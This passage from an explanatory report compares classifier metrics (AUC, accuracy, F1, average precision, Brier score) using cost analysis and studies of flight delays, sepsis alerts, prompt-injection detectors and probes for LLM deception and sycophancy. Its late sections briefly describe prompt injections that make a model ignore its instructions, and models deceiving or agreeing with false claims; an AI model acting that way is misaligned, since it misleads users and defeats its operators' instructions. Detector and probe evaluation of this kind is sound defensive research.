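Flach and colleagues argue that it is too optimistic to assume optimal thresholds, because many users know nothing about ROC curves or convex hulls, and a threshold chosen on validation data may not suit new data. Both points are true, but they don't make random thresholds realistic. A fraud team that sets its threshold on last month's payments will probably miss the optimum by a little, but it won't flag more than half of all payments half of the time, as a threshold drawn from a random case would. For users who do set thresholds optimally, Flach and colleagues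 recommend the area under the cost curve instead of the AUC.

### A metric for each way of setting the threshold

In 2012, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues extended this reasoning to other metrics. A model only produces scores, so its expected loss is undefined until someone specifies how to turn scores into decisions. They consider several rules for setting the threshold and, for each, calculate which metric the expected loss corresponds to when all cost shares are equally likely.

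| How the user sets the threshold | Corresponding metric |
|---|---|
| Keeps one threshold whatever the costs | Accuracy |
| Draws a threshold at random from 0 to 1 | Mean absolute error |
| Treats scores as probabilities and sets the threshold by the costs | Brier score |
| Flags a random share of cases | AUC |
| Flags a share of cases equal to *c* | AUC |
| Uses the best threshold for the costs | Area under the cost curve |

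Flagging a random share of cases is in effect the same as using a random case's score as the threshold. The other rule that leads to the AUC does respond to costs. If *c* is 0.8, the user flags the top 80% of cases. When the classes are equal in size, this rule has an expected loss of 0.079 for A and 0.093 for B. These losses are about half those from random thresholds, and much closer to the 0.063 and 0.074 that the models achieve at their best thresholds.

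The way a user sets thresholds can matter more than the choice of model. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compare a naive Bayes classifier with an AUC of 0.79 to a decision tree with an AUC of 0.67. The losses below use the researchers' scale, where the costs add up to 2.

| | Naive Bayes | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold of 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| Scores treated as probabilities | 0.328 | 0.231 |
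| Share flagged equals *c* | 0.188 | 0.248 |
| Best threshold on the same data | 0.095 | 0.209 |

Naive Bayes orders the cases better, but its scores are poor probabilities, so the tree is the better choice unless only the order of the scores will be used. The losses in the last row are the lowest but also the least trustworthy, because the thresholds were set on the same data used to measure the losses. The paper recommends the Brier score for models with reliable probabilities, the area under the cost curve when the hull is reliable enough to set thresholds, and the AUC when neither the probabilities nor the hull is reliable.

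That gives the AUC a definite role, but the rule behind it works badly when positives are rare. For model B at 1% prevalence and a cost ratio of 20, *c* is 0.952, so the rule flags 95.2% of the 1,000,000 cases. This would cost about 946,000, compared with 89,900 at B's corner and 200,000 for flagging nothing. The paper also has a version that replaces *c* with skew and computes the share flagged as if the classes were equal in size. Its cost is much lower, at about 139,000, but still about 1.5 times the cost at the corner. Anyone who knows the costs and prevalence well enough to apply either version could instead pick the lowest-cost point on a measured ROC curve.

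### Incoherent or inappropriate

In their reply, *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate measure…?*, Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimate that more than 6,000 papers a year were then using the AUC to measure classifier performance, and that about half of the papers with ROC curves summarised the curves by their area.

Their first step is to remove costs from the argument. Suppose every model's scores are calibrated probabilities, so that a threshold of 0.9 means the same thing for all of them. If thresholds come from the mixture of a model's scores, the average share of cases it classifies correctly is

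$$\frac{\pi^2 + (1-\pi)^2}{2} + 2\pi(1-\pi)\,\text{AUC}$$

This is the same average over random cases that Flach and colleagues use, and the mix of thresholds still varies between models. With equal classes, A's calibrated scores are 0.82 for 55% of cases and 0.11 for the rest, while B's are 0.98 for 30.5% and 0.29 for the rest. A team averaging over these thresholds would assume that it might require a 98% probability before acting if it bought B, but never if it bought A. The paper calls that irrational when each decision depends only on the probability for the case at hand.

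Hand and Anagnostopoulos accept that the AUC can be coherent when an outside constraint limits how many cases staff can flag. If a clinic can examine only 5% of the people it screens, the probability at which it acts can reasonably differ between models. The uncertainty is then about the share flagged, and a distribution over that share can be the same for every model. The interpretation by Flach and colleagues is therefore consistent in such cases, but the AUC treats every share from 0 to 100% as equally likely. Hand and Anagnostopoulos doubt that anyone planning a screening programme thinks they are as likely to examine almost everyone as almost no one. They conclude that the AUC is either incoherent or inappropriate, depending on how the user sets thresholds.

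The AUC can give most of its weight to cases that don't matter to a team with a fixed review capacity. If staff can check at most 1% of payments, only 1% of the AUC's weight falls on shares they could handle. Applying the same weights to every model helps little when almost all of them are irrelevant to the team.

Baranovski thinks each side has a point, because the AUC treats all models alike as a measure of ranking but not as an average over costs. He proposes an alternative that needs no explicit costs. A team writes down its policy as the probability of acting on each score, then calculates the share of positives the policy would act on minus the share of negatives. The policy is the same for every model, so they are all judged the same way. But because the policy depends on the score itself, a score of 0.7 has to lead to the same probability of acting whichever model produced it.

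### Consistent weights can still favour the wrong model

Fixing the weights removes Hand's objection, but an average over costs can still select the wrong model for a particular deployment. With equally common classes and equal weights on every cost share, the expected minimum loss is 0.063 for A and 0.074 for B. This comparison uses the same costs for both models and the best threshold for each, so it avoids the AUC's inconsistency, but it still ranks A first. A is the wrong choice for a deployment that can't accept an FPR above 1%, because B finds far more of the positives within that limit.

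There is also no single neutral way to weight costs equally. At 1% prevalence, weighting every cost share equally favours B, with an expected loss of 0.0039 per case against 0.0048 for A. Weighting every value of skew equally favours A at any prevalence. Both weightings are uniform and treat the two models alike, so consistency alone is not a reason to choose one weighting over the other.

The choice of weights can change which classifier has the lower expected cost only if the plausible cost ratios lie on both sides of the break-even ratio, which is 62.7 at 1% prevalence. Suppose a false alarm costs 1 and a miss will cost either 40 or 150. On 1,000,000 cases, B's total cost is 68,100 lower than A's if a miss costs 40, and A's is 261,900 lower than B's if a miss costs 150. A therefore has the lower expected cost when the chance that a miss costs 150 is above about 21%.

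## What accuracy, F1, average precision and the Brier score assume

Other common metrics also assume particular costs, although few of their formulas include any. At 1% prevalence, the break-even cost ratio between A and B is 62.7. B has the lower cost below that ratio, and A has the lower cost above it. The table compares seven metrics at that prevalence. The first four need a threshold, so the table uses the corner of each model's ROC curve. The last two assume calibrated probabilities, and lower values are better for both.

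| Metric | Model A | Model B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.801 | 0.986 | B |
| Youden's index | 0.70 | 0.59 | A |
| F1 | 0.083 | 0.463 | B |
| Matthews correlation | 0.17 | 0.47 | B |
| Average precision | 0.041 | 0.238 | B |
| Brier score | 0.0096 | 0.0077 | B |
| Log loss | 0.045 | 0.037 | B |

Youden's index selects A, but a team with a cost ratio of 20 should choose B. The other six metrics select B, which is the wrong choice for a team with a cost ratio of 200.

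### Accuracy and Youden's index

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the classifier gets right:

$$\text{accuracy} = \pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)(1-\text{FPR})$$

A miss and a false alarm lower accuracy by the same amount. Ranking models by accuracy is therefore the same as ranking them by expected cost with a cost ratio of 1 and the test set's prevalence. Flores and colleagues point out that in criminal sentencing, this would give wrongful imprisonment exactly the same weight as wrongful release.

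Accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally, so when positives are rare, flagging no cases usually scores highest. At 1% prevalence, either model would reach 99.0% accuracy this way, which beats B's 98.6% and A's 80.1%. A team that tuned its fraud detector's threshold for accuracy would therefore detect no fraud.

The proportion of positives in the test set matters as much as the costs. On a test set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, A is 85% accurate and B is 79.5% accurate. B becomes the more accurate classifier when fewer than about 39% of cases are positive. Balancing the test set for convenience can therefore reverse the ranking that accuracy would give in deployment.

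Youden's index, TPR − FPR, gives a percentage point of TPR the same weight as a point of FPR, so its equal-cost lines have a slope of 1. This implies that a false negative costs (1 − π)/π times as much as a false positive. The ratio is 1 when the classes are equal in size and 99 when 1% of cases are positive. The index therefore assumes that error costs are inversely proportional to class size, so missing every positive would cost as much as flagging every negative. A ratio of 99 might happen to suit a rare cancer, but the harm from missing a case doesn't increase just because the disease is rarer.

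For a ROC curve with a single corner, the maximum of Youden's index equals the Gini coefficient, so the index ranks A and B in the same order as the AUC. At a cost ratio of 20, choosing by Youden's index means running A at its corner, which costs more than flagging nothing and more than twice as much as running B.

*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) objects to choosing thresholds with Youden's index. Its example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, tested on 894 women, 49% of whom had a malignant tumour. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds between 5% and 40% for advanced surgery. The usual recommendation is 10%, which implies that a false negative is 9 times as bad as a false positive. For calibrated probabilities, Youden's index is highest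 when the threshold equals the prevalence, here 49%, which is above every threshold the clinicians proposed.

### F1 and the Matthews correlation

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN), it is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\text{TP}}{2\,\text{TP} + \text{FP} + \text{FN}}$$

Rearranging this formula gives the costs that F1 implies. All operating points with the same F1 lie on a straight line in ROC space, and they also have equal total cost if a miss costs 2/F1 − 1 times as much as a false alarm. This ratio is 3.3 for B, whose F1 is 0.463, and 23 for A, whose F1 is 0.083. The implied trade-off therefore depends on how well the model already performs, which is similar to Hand's complaint about the AUC. Since F1 is at most 1, the ratio is at least 1, so a false alarm never counts for more than a miss under F1.

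Both implied ratios are well below 62.7, so F1 ranks B first. F_β generalizes F1 and gives more weight to TPR as β increases. The usual alternative, F2, still ranks B first, by 0.54 to 0.18. F_β ranks A first only when β is above about 6, a value few researchers would think to try.

F1 also depends on the prevalence of the test set. It ranks A first once more than 27% of cases are positive, and with equal classes the scores are 0.86 for A and 0.75 for B. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored 100 runs of random predictions at each of many class ratios. As positives became more common, the average F1 rose to about 0.70, while the averages for AUC and the Matthews correlation stayed in the middle of their ranges. An F1 of 0.70 can therefore come from a good detector or from random guessing, depending on the dataset's class ratio.

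Swapping which class counts as positive changes F1 too. At a 10% threshold, ADNEX correctly flagged 414 malignant tumours and missed 20. It also flagged 164 benign tumours and correctly classified the other 296 as benign. Its F1 is 0.82 with malignant tumours as the positive class and 0.76 with benign ones.

When a classifier flags as many cases as there are positives, its precision, TPR and F1 are equal. *VAE-Inf* (2026), which proposes a classifier for imbalanced data, sets each threshold this way. On a credit card dataset where 0.17% of transactions are fraudulent, it flags the top 0.17%. For A and B at 1% prevalence, this F1 would be 0.043 and 0.377, the same as their TPRs when staff can review 1% of cases. It is a sensible measure for a team with that review capacity, but most teams' capacity is unrelated to the prevalence.

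The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between the decisions and the true classes, with each coded as 0 or 1. Writing *q* for the share of cases flagged, it equals

$$\text{MCC} = (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR})\sqrt{\frac{\pi(1-\pi)}{q(1-q)}}$$

This is Youden's index multiplied by a factor that, when positives are rare, shrinks as the model flags more cases. A flags 20.7% of cases, so its index of 0.70 is multiplied by 0.25. B flags 1.6%, so its index of 0.59 is multiplied by 0.80.

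The Matthews correlation uses all four cells of the confusion table, and some researchers recommend it as the most comprehensive summary for that reason. It still implies a tradeoff between missed positives and false alarms. At A's corner, catching one more positive raises the correlation if it adds fewer than about 44 false alarms, while at B's corner the limit is about 4. Like F1, the correlation ranks A first when positives are common enough, which for the correlation means above 37%.

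Van Calster and colleagues apply two tests to 32 metrics. A metric should be "proper", meaning that no incorrect set of probabilities can beat the correct ones on average, and it should either leave out the harms of misclassification or weigh them correctly. F1 is the only metric that fails both tests. To show the practical effect, they correct ADNEX's probabilities, which were too low. The data contained 23% more cancers than the model predicted. The correction improved the Brier score and log loss, but at the 10% threshold it considerably worsened accuracy, Youden's index, F1 and the Matthews correlation. With higher probabilities, the model found more cancers but also raised more false alarms, which these four metrics penalised far more heavily than a 10% threshold implies.

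### Average precision

Average precision is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each positive's score. It approximates the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against TPR. In the seven-case set, the precision is 1, 1 and 0.75 at the three positives, so the average is 0.917, which happens to equal the AUC. If we replace each negative with ten copies, the AUC stays the same, but the precision at the third positive drops to 3/13 and the average drops to 0.74.

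McDermott and colleagues put the two metrics in the same form. Each takes the FPR at every positive's score, and they differ only in how they weight it:

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \text{mean}\left[\text{FPR}\right], \qquad \text{AP} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\text{mean}\!\left[\frac{\text{FPR}}{\text{share flagged}}\right]$$

AUC and average precision both average over the positive cases, using each one's score as a threshold. AUC weights the false positive rate at each threshold equally, while average precision divides it by the share of all cases flagged at that threshold. That share is small near the top of the ranking, so average precision gives much more weight to false alarms there.

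To see which fixes improve each metric most, suppose a negative is ranked directly above a positive and the two swap places. The AUC rises by the same amount wherever the pair is in the ranking, as discussed earlier. If the positive was in position *k* and was the *j*th positive from the top, average precision changes only because the precision at that positive rises from *j/k* to *j*/(*k* − 1).

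In a fraud team's ranking, moving the first fraud from second place to first raises the precision at that fraud by 0.5. Moving the 100th fraud from 1,000th place to 999th raises it by 0.0001. The first move therefore raises average precision about 5,000 times as much as the second.

McDermott and colleagues state as a theorem that fixing a higher-scoring mistake always raises average precision more than fixing a lower-scoring one. That is usually true, but the theorem needs a condition that the paper omits. The proof leaves out the effect of the swap on the number of cases flagged at the positive's score. Suppose ten cases are ranked, from highest score to lowest, as four negatives, four positives, one negative and one positive. Fixing the higher mistake, by swapping the fourth negative with the first positive, raises the precision at that positive from 1/5 to 1/4, a gain of 0.050. Fixing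 the lower one, by swapping the last negative with the last positive, raises the precision at that positive from 5/10 to 5/9, a gain of 0.056. The theorem holds if precision never rises as the threshold falls, as is always true of a concave ROC curve.

This emphasis on high scores doesn't depend on positives being rare. With classes of equal size, average precision still ranks B first, by 0.85 to 0.80, although the AUC ranks A first, by 0.850 to 0.795. B's upper band contains almost no negatives, which raises its average precision at every prevalence used here.

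Average precision can also give the most weight to the wrong places near the top of the ranking. Suppose the fraud team checks the first 50 payments each day, and 20 of the first 51 are fraudulent, including the 51st. Moving that payment up one place gets it caught, while moving the first fraudulent payment from second place to first doesn't change what the team catches. Yet the second move raises average precision about 64 times as much.

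### Groups with different prevalence

When a model serves groups with different prevalence, emphasizing high scores also gives more weight to mistakes in the group with more positives, because most high-scoring mistakes will come from that group. A calibrated model can give only a few high scores in a group where positives are rare. If 1% of a group is positive, at most 2% of its members can have a predicted probability above 50%, because otherwise more than 1% would be positive.

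McDermott and colleagues prove a version of this for two groups. If the model is calibrated in the low-prevalence group, then as prevalence there falls towards zero and the other group stays the same, the most valuable mistake to fix almost always involves two members of the high-prevalence group. The proof assumes that the highest-scoring mistake is the most valuable one, so it needs the same condition on precision. When that condition holds, a developer who tunes a model for average precision has little reason to improve it for the low-prevalence group.

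They tested the effect by simulation, with prevalences of 5% and 1% in the two groups and a starting AUC of about 0.85. One procedure fixed one mistake at a time. When it optimized average precision, the high-prevalence group's AUC improved much more than the other group's, and when it optimized AUC, both improved at a similar rate. This result was nearly inevitable, because the procedure for average precision always fixed the highest-scoring mistake.

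The second procedure is more informative. It shuffled nearby scores at random, kept the best of several shuffles and repeated this for 25 steps, so a step could make one group's ranking worse. Selecting by average precision lowered the AUC in the low-prevalence group, while selecting by AUC raised it in both groups. But each group had only 100 cases, so the low-prevalence group, at 1%, had about one positive. These simulations are therefore weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a large dataset.

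The evidence from real data is weaker. McDermott and colleagues trained boosted decision trees on four datasets, covering income, reoffending, passing the bar exam and deaths in intensive care, and compared groups by sex and by race. For each model, they measured how much better the AUC was in the group with higher prevalence, and checked whether that gap tracked overall average precision more closely than overall AUC. Results were mixed where the groups had similar prevalence, but where prevalence differed more, average precision favoured the high-prevalence group more than AUC did. Across the eight comparisons, the size of this effect had a rank correlation of 0.905 with the difference in prevalence. The largest ratio of prevalence between groups was less than 3, compared with 5 in the simulations, so the data don't cover the extreme differences that the theorem describes.

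### The dispute over rare positives

Many researchers believe that average precision is the better metric whenever positives are rare. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers, with help from a language model, and found 424 that make this claim. Of these, 167 cite no source for it, and another 135 cite only papers that don't make the claim.

The advice is still common. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, describes the precision-recall curve as often more informative when classes are skewed. *VAE-Inf* favors average precision for the same reason. *Comprehensive language-image pre-training for 3D medical image understanding* (2025) selects the classifier with the highest area under the precision-recall curve on validation data, because many abnormalities are rare.

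*VAE-Inf* relies on *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which makes its case with simulated classifiers. One of these finds half of the positives at an FPR of 0.16. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, it raises 160 false alarms for 500 true ones. With 10,000 negatives, it raises 1,600 false alarms for the same 500, and its precision falls from about 75% to about 25%. The point on the ROC plot is the same in both cases, so someone who looked only at that plot could easily think the second result was as good as the first.

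Saito and Rehmsmeier also compare this classifier with another that has the same AUC, 0.8, but ranks more of its positives near the top. The score distributions imply that at an FPR of 1%, the second classifier finds 32% of the positives and the first finds 4%. Average precision favors the second classifier, which is the right choice for a laboratory that can test only the top few candidates. However, the ROC curves cross at an FPR of about 28%. At an FPR of 50%, which might be acceptable for a cheap first screening test, the first classifier finds 94% of the positives and the second finds 84%.

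Their real example uses programs that search a genome for microRNA genes, which produce small regulatory molecules. The test set comes from a worm genome and has 111 positives and 13,444 negatives.

| Program | AUC | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |
| ProMiR | 0.711 | 0.035 |
| miPred | 0.707 | 0.024 |
| RNAfold | 0.706 | 0.015 |

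RNAmicro has the higher AUC, but MiRFinder has the larger precision-recall area. A biologist who has to confirm each candidate by experiment would probably prefer MiRFinder. Its precision-recall area is still low, which indicates that most of its candidates would be false, and an AUC of 0.886 does not show this.

Saito and Rehmsmeier are right that people who use a classifier on rare positives need to know its precision, which a ROC plot doesn't show. That is a reason to report precision, but not to choose models by average precision. McDermott and colleagues point out that when two models are compared on the same test set, what matters is which improvements raise the metric most, not whether its values look high or low. The 2015 simulation supports them, since average precision ranks the same classifier first with 1,000 negatives as with 10,000. The rarity of positives changes the values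 of average precision, but the ranking comes from the weight it puts on high scores.

Van Calster and colleagues also reject average precision for medical use, partly because it ignores true negatives. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the true negatives on a given test set are all the negatives minus the false alarms, so a metric that counts false alarms also accounts for true negatives. Their other objections, that average precision has no clear interpretation and changes with prevalence, are harder to answer.

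McDermott and colleagues recommend average precision when false alarms are expensive and fairness between groups is not a concern, as when chemists choose which molecules to test in costly experiments. For early cancer screening they recommend AUC, because the mistakes that matter there have low scores, and average precision gives those the least weight. But AUC gives all mistakes equal weight, so if the threshold range for a screening programme is known, it would be better to compare models within that range.

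Neither metric suits a team with a strict limit on the share of its alarms that may be false. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both for that reason and instead maximizes TPR within that limit. If at most half of the alarms may be false, neither A nor B is usable at 1% prevalence, because A's precision never exceeds 4.3% and B's never exceeds 38%. B is unusable here even though its average precision is almost six times A's.

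### The Brier score and log loss

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. It measures forecast quality, but it is also an average of error costs if users treat the predictions as correct probabilities and flag a case when its probability *p* is above 1 − *c*, where *c* is the cost share.

Suppose *c* is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A positive with predicted probability *p* is a miss whenever *c* is below 1 − *p*, and each miss costs *c*. A negative with the same prediction is a false alarm whenever *c* is above 1 − *p*, and each false alarm costs 1 − *c*. The average costs are

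$$\int_0^{1-p} c\,dc = \frac{(1-p)^2}{2}, \qquad \int_{1-p}^{1} (1-c)\,dc = \frac{p^2}{2}$$

Averaged over all cost shares, the loss on each example, positive or negative, is half its squared error, so the Brier score is twice the average loss. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues make the two costs add up to 2 instead of 1, so in their version the Brier score equals the average loss.

Log loss is −ln *p* for a positive and −ln(1 − *p*) for a negative, averaged over all cases. It comes from the same calculation with each cost share weighted by 1/(*c*(1 − *c*)), which gives much more weight to values near 0 and 1. Flores and colleagues explain that this weights all values of the logarithm of the cost ratio equally. Ratios from 1 to 10 therefore count as much as ratios from 10 to 100. This makes log loss more sensitive to errors in very small probabilities, which matter when a miss would be disastrous.

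Both metrics take calibration into account, unlike the AUC and average precision. Dividing all of B's calibrated probabilities by ten wouldn't change its AUC, but would raise its Brier score from 0.0077 to 0.0096, about the same as A's. This change would hurt a team that uses the probabilities to decide which cases to flag. At a cost ratio of 20, the team would flag cases above 4.8%, but B's upper band would now have a predicted probability of only 3.8%, so the team would flag nothing. A team that chose its threshold from B's measured ROC curve would make the same decisions as before, so the higher Brier score would overstate its loss.

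Van Calster and colleagues recommend the Brier score and log loss for comparing models on the same dataset because both are strictly proper, meaning only the correct probabilities achieve the best expected score. However, the correct probabilities are only the best forecast from the available information, and two calibrated models can use different information, as A and B do. Their ranking then depends on how the metric weights each model's strengths.

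For that comparison, the Brier score gives half its weight to cost ratios below 1, where a false alarm is worse than a miss, and less than 2% to ratios above 62.7, where A has a lower expected cost than B. It therefore ranks B first at 1% prevalence, which is wrong for a team with a ratio of 200. Log loss gives more weight to high ratios but still ranks B first. When the classes are balanced, the Brier score ranks A first, by 0.126 to 0.147, although B would still be the right choice under a 1% ceiling on FPR.

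The Brier score can rank a useful test below simply assuming that every patient is healthy. Flores and colleagues reproduce a simulation by Assel and colleagues in which 20% of patients have a disease. A very sensitive yes-or-no test has a Brier score of 0.41, while assuming that every patient is healthy has a better score of 0.20. But if doctors would treat anyone with a risk above 5%, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The sensitive test then has the lowest expected loss of the eight options in the simulation, and assuming that everyone is healthy has the highest. A clipped version of the Brier score, which averages only over a chosen range of risk thresholds, avoids most of this problem.

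### Which metrics researchers report

Flores and colleagues reviewed 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences: ICML (machine learning), FAccT (fairness, accountability and transparency) and CHIL (health). They used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to find the papers that evaluate binary classifiers and list their metrics. The percentages below are shares of those papers, and a paper can report several metrics.

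| Metric | ICML | FAccT | CHIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 55.8% | 61.3% | 33.6% |
| AUC | not given | not given | 78.8% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 8.7% | 2.9% | 27.7% |

The Brier score and log loss appeared in fewer than 15% of papers. The researchers confirmed the main pattern with a stronger language model, and they checked a handful of papers themselves and found the labels for these three metrics reliable. They don't report how many papers had binary classifiers, so it is hard to judge how precise the percentages are, especially for the smaller conferences.

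The popularity of accuracy doesn't prove that researchers are choosing the wrong models. Some of the papers may use balanced data to compare training methods, where weighting both kinds of error equally is a harmless convention. The convention is more worrying in papers about decisions such as sentencing or lending, where the two kinds of error harm different people and few would call them equally bad.

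## Measured cases where AUC and deployed performance disagree

Hand's two bank-customer models ranked in the opposite order when he used H instead of AUC, but that example only compares two summary numbers. Five studies from 2026 count how many positives a model catches at a low FPR or with a limited number of reviews.

In some of these studies, the model with the higher AUC catches fewer positives than a rival under the same limit, so a team choosing by AUC would have picked the wrong model. In others, a model has a high AUC but catches few positives at a low FPR. The AUC describes that model poorly, but the model may still be the best one available.

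### Flight delays and review capacity

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, gave AI coding agents a working classifier and asked them to improve it. The classifier predicts whether a US flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, using eight fields such as carrier, route and departure time. It trains on 100,000 flights from 2005 and is finally scored by its AUC on a million flights from 2006, half of them late, that no agent sees. One agent made 52 separate attempts with the same language model. Its best attempt that followed the rules had an AUC of 0.7695, and an attempt near the median had 0.7471.

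The researchers illustrate the financial value of such a gap with a hypothetical team that sees 1,000,000 cases a month, 1% of them positive. Each false alarm costs $10 and each miss costs $100.

| Cases reviewed each month | Positives caught, AUC 0.7471 | Positives caught, AUC 0.7695 | Extra positives from the higher-AUC model | Monthly saving from the higher-AUC model (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
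| 5,000 | 603 | 562 | −41 | −$4,500 |
| 20,000 | 1,287 | 1,351 | 64 | $7,000 |
| 100,000 | 3,462 | 3,714 | 252 | $27,700 |

With 5,000 reviews, the lower-AUC model catches 41 more positives. Both models use all 5,000 reviews, so each extra positive replaces a false alarm and saves about $110. The higher-AUC model starts to catch more positives somewhere between an FPR of 0.45% (5,000 reviews) and 1.9% (20,000 reviews).

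At these costs, reviewing cases saves money only if at least 9% of them are positive. With 5,000 reviews, 11% of the cases are positive for one model and 12% for the other, so both models save money. With 20,000 reviews, the share falls below 7% for both, and the team would lose less by reviewing nothing. Of the three capacities in the table, 5,000 is the only one at which either model is worth using, and at that capacity the model with the higher AUC is the wrong choice.

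Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka call the table illustrative. They selected both models and calculated the savings on the same million flights, so the dollar figures are not validated. They also changed only the prevalence and assumed that the cases within each class would stay the same. The classifier uses the actual departure time, which would not be available for a forecast made before departure.

The reversal probably isn't due to chance in the test data, because the gap of 0.4 percentage points in TPR corresponds to about 2,000 of the 500,000 late flights. But the gap may not last, because when the researchers ran the agents' programs on flights from 2007, the average improvement in AUC over the starting code was a third as large as on the 2006 flights.

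### Sepsis alerts with limited staff

In many hospitals, a high score only prompts staff to act, and they may ignore the prompt or check patients the model didn't flag. *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) works out which threshold and which model are best in that situation.

In one example, 100 people each have a 10% chance of requesting a service on their own and a 60% chance if the provider flags and contacts them. The value of serving each person is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model ranks people perfectly by that value. If there are more requests than places, the provider fills the places at random. Flagging the top 40 people produces 30 requests on average. If the service has 40 places, an average of ten stay empty, and the provider would do better to flag 60 people.

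If the service has only 10 places, the best policy is to flag about 30 people, even though this produces 25 requests. Flagging nobody would also fill the places, but with people whose average value is only 0.50. Flagging the top 10 raises the average to 0.65, and flagging the top 30 raises it to 0.71, because the flagged people increasingly outnumber those who would have come anyway. Flagging more than that brings in too many people of lower value. So even when places are very scarce, the provider has no reason to use the strictest thresholds, and a model's performance at them doesn't matter.

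The medical case uses records of 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals to compare two models that predict whether a patient will develop sepsis within eight hours. One is a widely available commercial model from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems, and has an AUC of 0.826. The other is an XGBoost model, a set of boosted decision trees, which the researchers trained on the hospitals' data and which has an AUC of 0.806.

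In the simulation, one physician assistant covers 200 patients during a shift. The assistant has a 10% chance of being prompted to check on a patient who has no alert and a 60% chance for a patient who has one, but has time for only a limited number of checks. The researchers drew 8,000 random groups of 200 patients, ran each model at its own best threshold, and counted the sepsis cases that the assistant reached in time.

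When staff had time for 10 to 30 checks, the XGBoost model did better than Epic's despite its lower AUC. It led to 13.1% more timely checks of sepsis patients on average, and up to 22.8% more depending on capacity. The paper proposes a metric called Operational AUC, which in this setting equals the expected share of true cases that staff reach. Its average over that range of capacities is 0.39 for the XGBoost model and 0.34 for Epic's.

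This again happens because the curves cross. When staff are scarcest, the best threshold flags 4.6% of patients with the XGBoost model and 8.0% with Epic's. With 30 checks, the best policy for either model flags about 10%. The XGBoost model has the higher TPR at these flagging rates, while Epic's has the higher AUC because it performs better when a hospital flags more patients.

This is a true reversal, but it comes from a simulation. No hospital ran the two models side by side, and the researchers estimated the chances of a check by consulting a clinician rather than observing staff. The simulation also assumes that the assistant picks at random among the patients who need a check. An assistant who started with the highest scores would rely on a different part of the curve. Chan and colleagues say they don't intend the XGBoost model as a clinical recommendation.

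The choice of threshold could matter more than the choice of model. Always flagging the top 20% or the top 40% of patients, regardless of staffing, resulted in up to 40% fewer timely checks than using the best threshold.

### Prompt-injection detectors at three false positive rates

A prompt injection is text intended to make a language model ignore its instructions. In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda (2026) trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on prompts from other sources. They repeated the training on three splits of the data and averaged the results.

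Their hardest test set has 339 attacks and 339 harmless prompts that contain attack-like wording. The table shows four of the detectors. The first, TF-IDF, scores prompts by their words and word pairs. DeBERTa and RoBERTa are language models that the researchers fine-tuned as classifiers. The last combines RoBERTa's output with scores from hand-written rules for detecting signs of an attack, such as an attempt to cancel earlier instructions.

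| Detector | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | TPR at 10% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.923 | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| DeBERTa | 0.878 | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| RoBERTa | 0.834 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| RoBERTa with rules | 0.762 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

In three pairs of detectors in the table, the one with the higher AUC catches fewer attacks at an FPR of 1%. TF-IDF catches fewer than DeBERTa, both at that FPR and at 5%. TF-IDF also catches slightly fewer than RoBERTa with rules, and RoBERTa alone catches less than half as many as RoBERTa with rules. At an FPR of 10%, the detector with the higher AUC catches more attacks in all three pairs.

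The evidence for the reversal between TF-IDF and DeBERTa is weak. The standard deviation of DeBERTa's TPR across the three training runs is 0.19 at an FPR of 1%, and almost 0.4 at 5% and 10%. The same figures would result if DeBERTa had beaten TF-IDF on AUC and all three TPRs in two runs and lost on all of them in the third. The reversal would then come from averaging and would not appear in any single run. An FPR of 1% on this test set also amounts to only three harmless prompts. The gap between TF-IDF and RoBERTa with rules is smaller than TF-IDF's standard deviation of 0.09. The reversal between RoBERTa with and without rules is more convincing because their results vary less, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.11 at an FPR of 1%, though three runs are very few.

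The reversal is more consistent for a detector that sends prompts it is unsure about to a second model. On two other test sets, its AUCs are 0.784 and 0.769, versus 0.673 and 0.743 for TF-IDF. Yet at an FPR of 1% it catches no attacks in any of the three runs, while TF-IDF catches 11% on one set and 4% on the other. The larger set has 1,993 harmless prompts, so a few odd cases can't explain the result there.

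Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration explains most of the failures at low FPRs, though they didn't test this. It can't explain a single model's failures, because the TPR at a given FPR depends only on the order of the scores. But if a detector mixes scores from two models that use different scales, harmless prompts scored by one can rank above attacks scored by the other. Such a mismatch near the top of the ranking would ruin detection at low FPRs while leaving most pairs in the right order.

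### Probes for deception, high stakes and sycophancy

In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) trained five probes each for deception, high-stakes conversations, and sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. Like the probes Kramár and colleagues use, these read a language model's internal activations. The probes differ from one another in whether they use logistic regression or the difference between the two classes' average activations, and in how they combine activations from different words.

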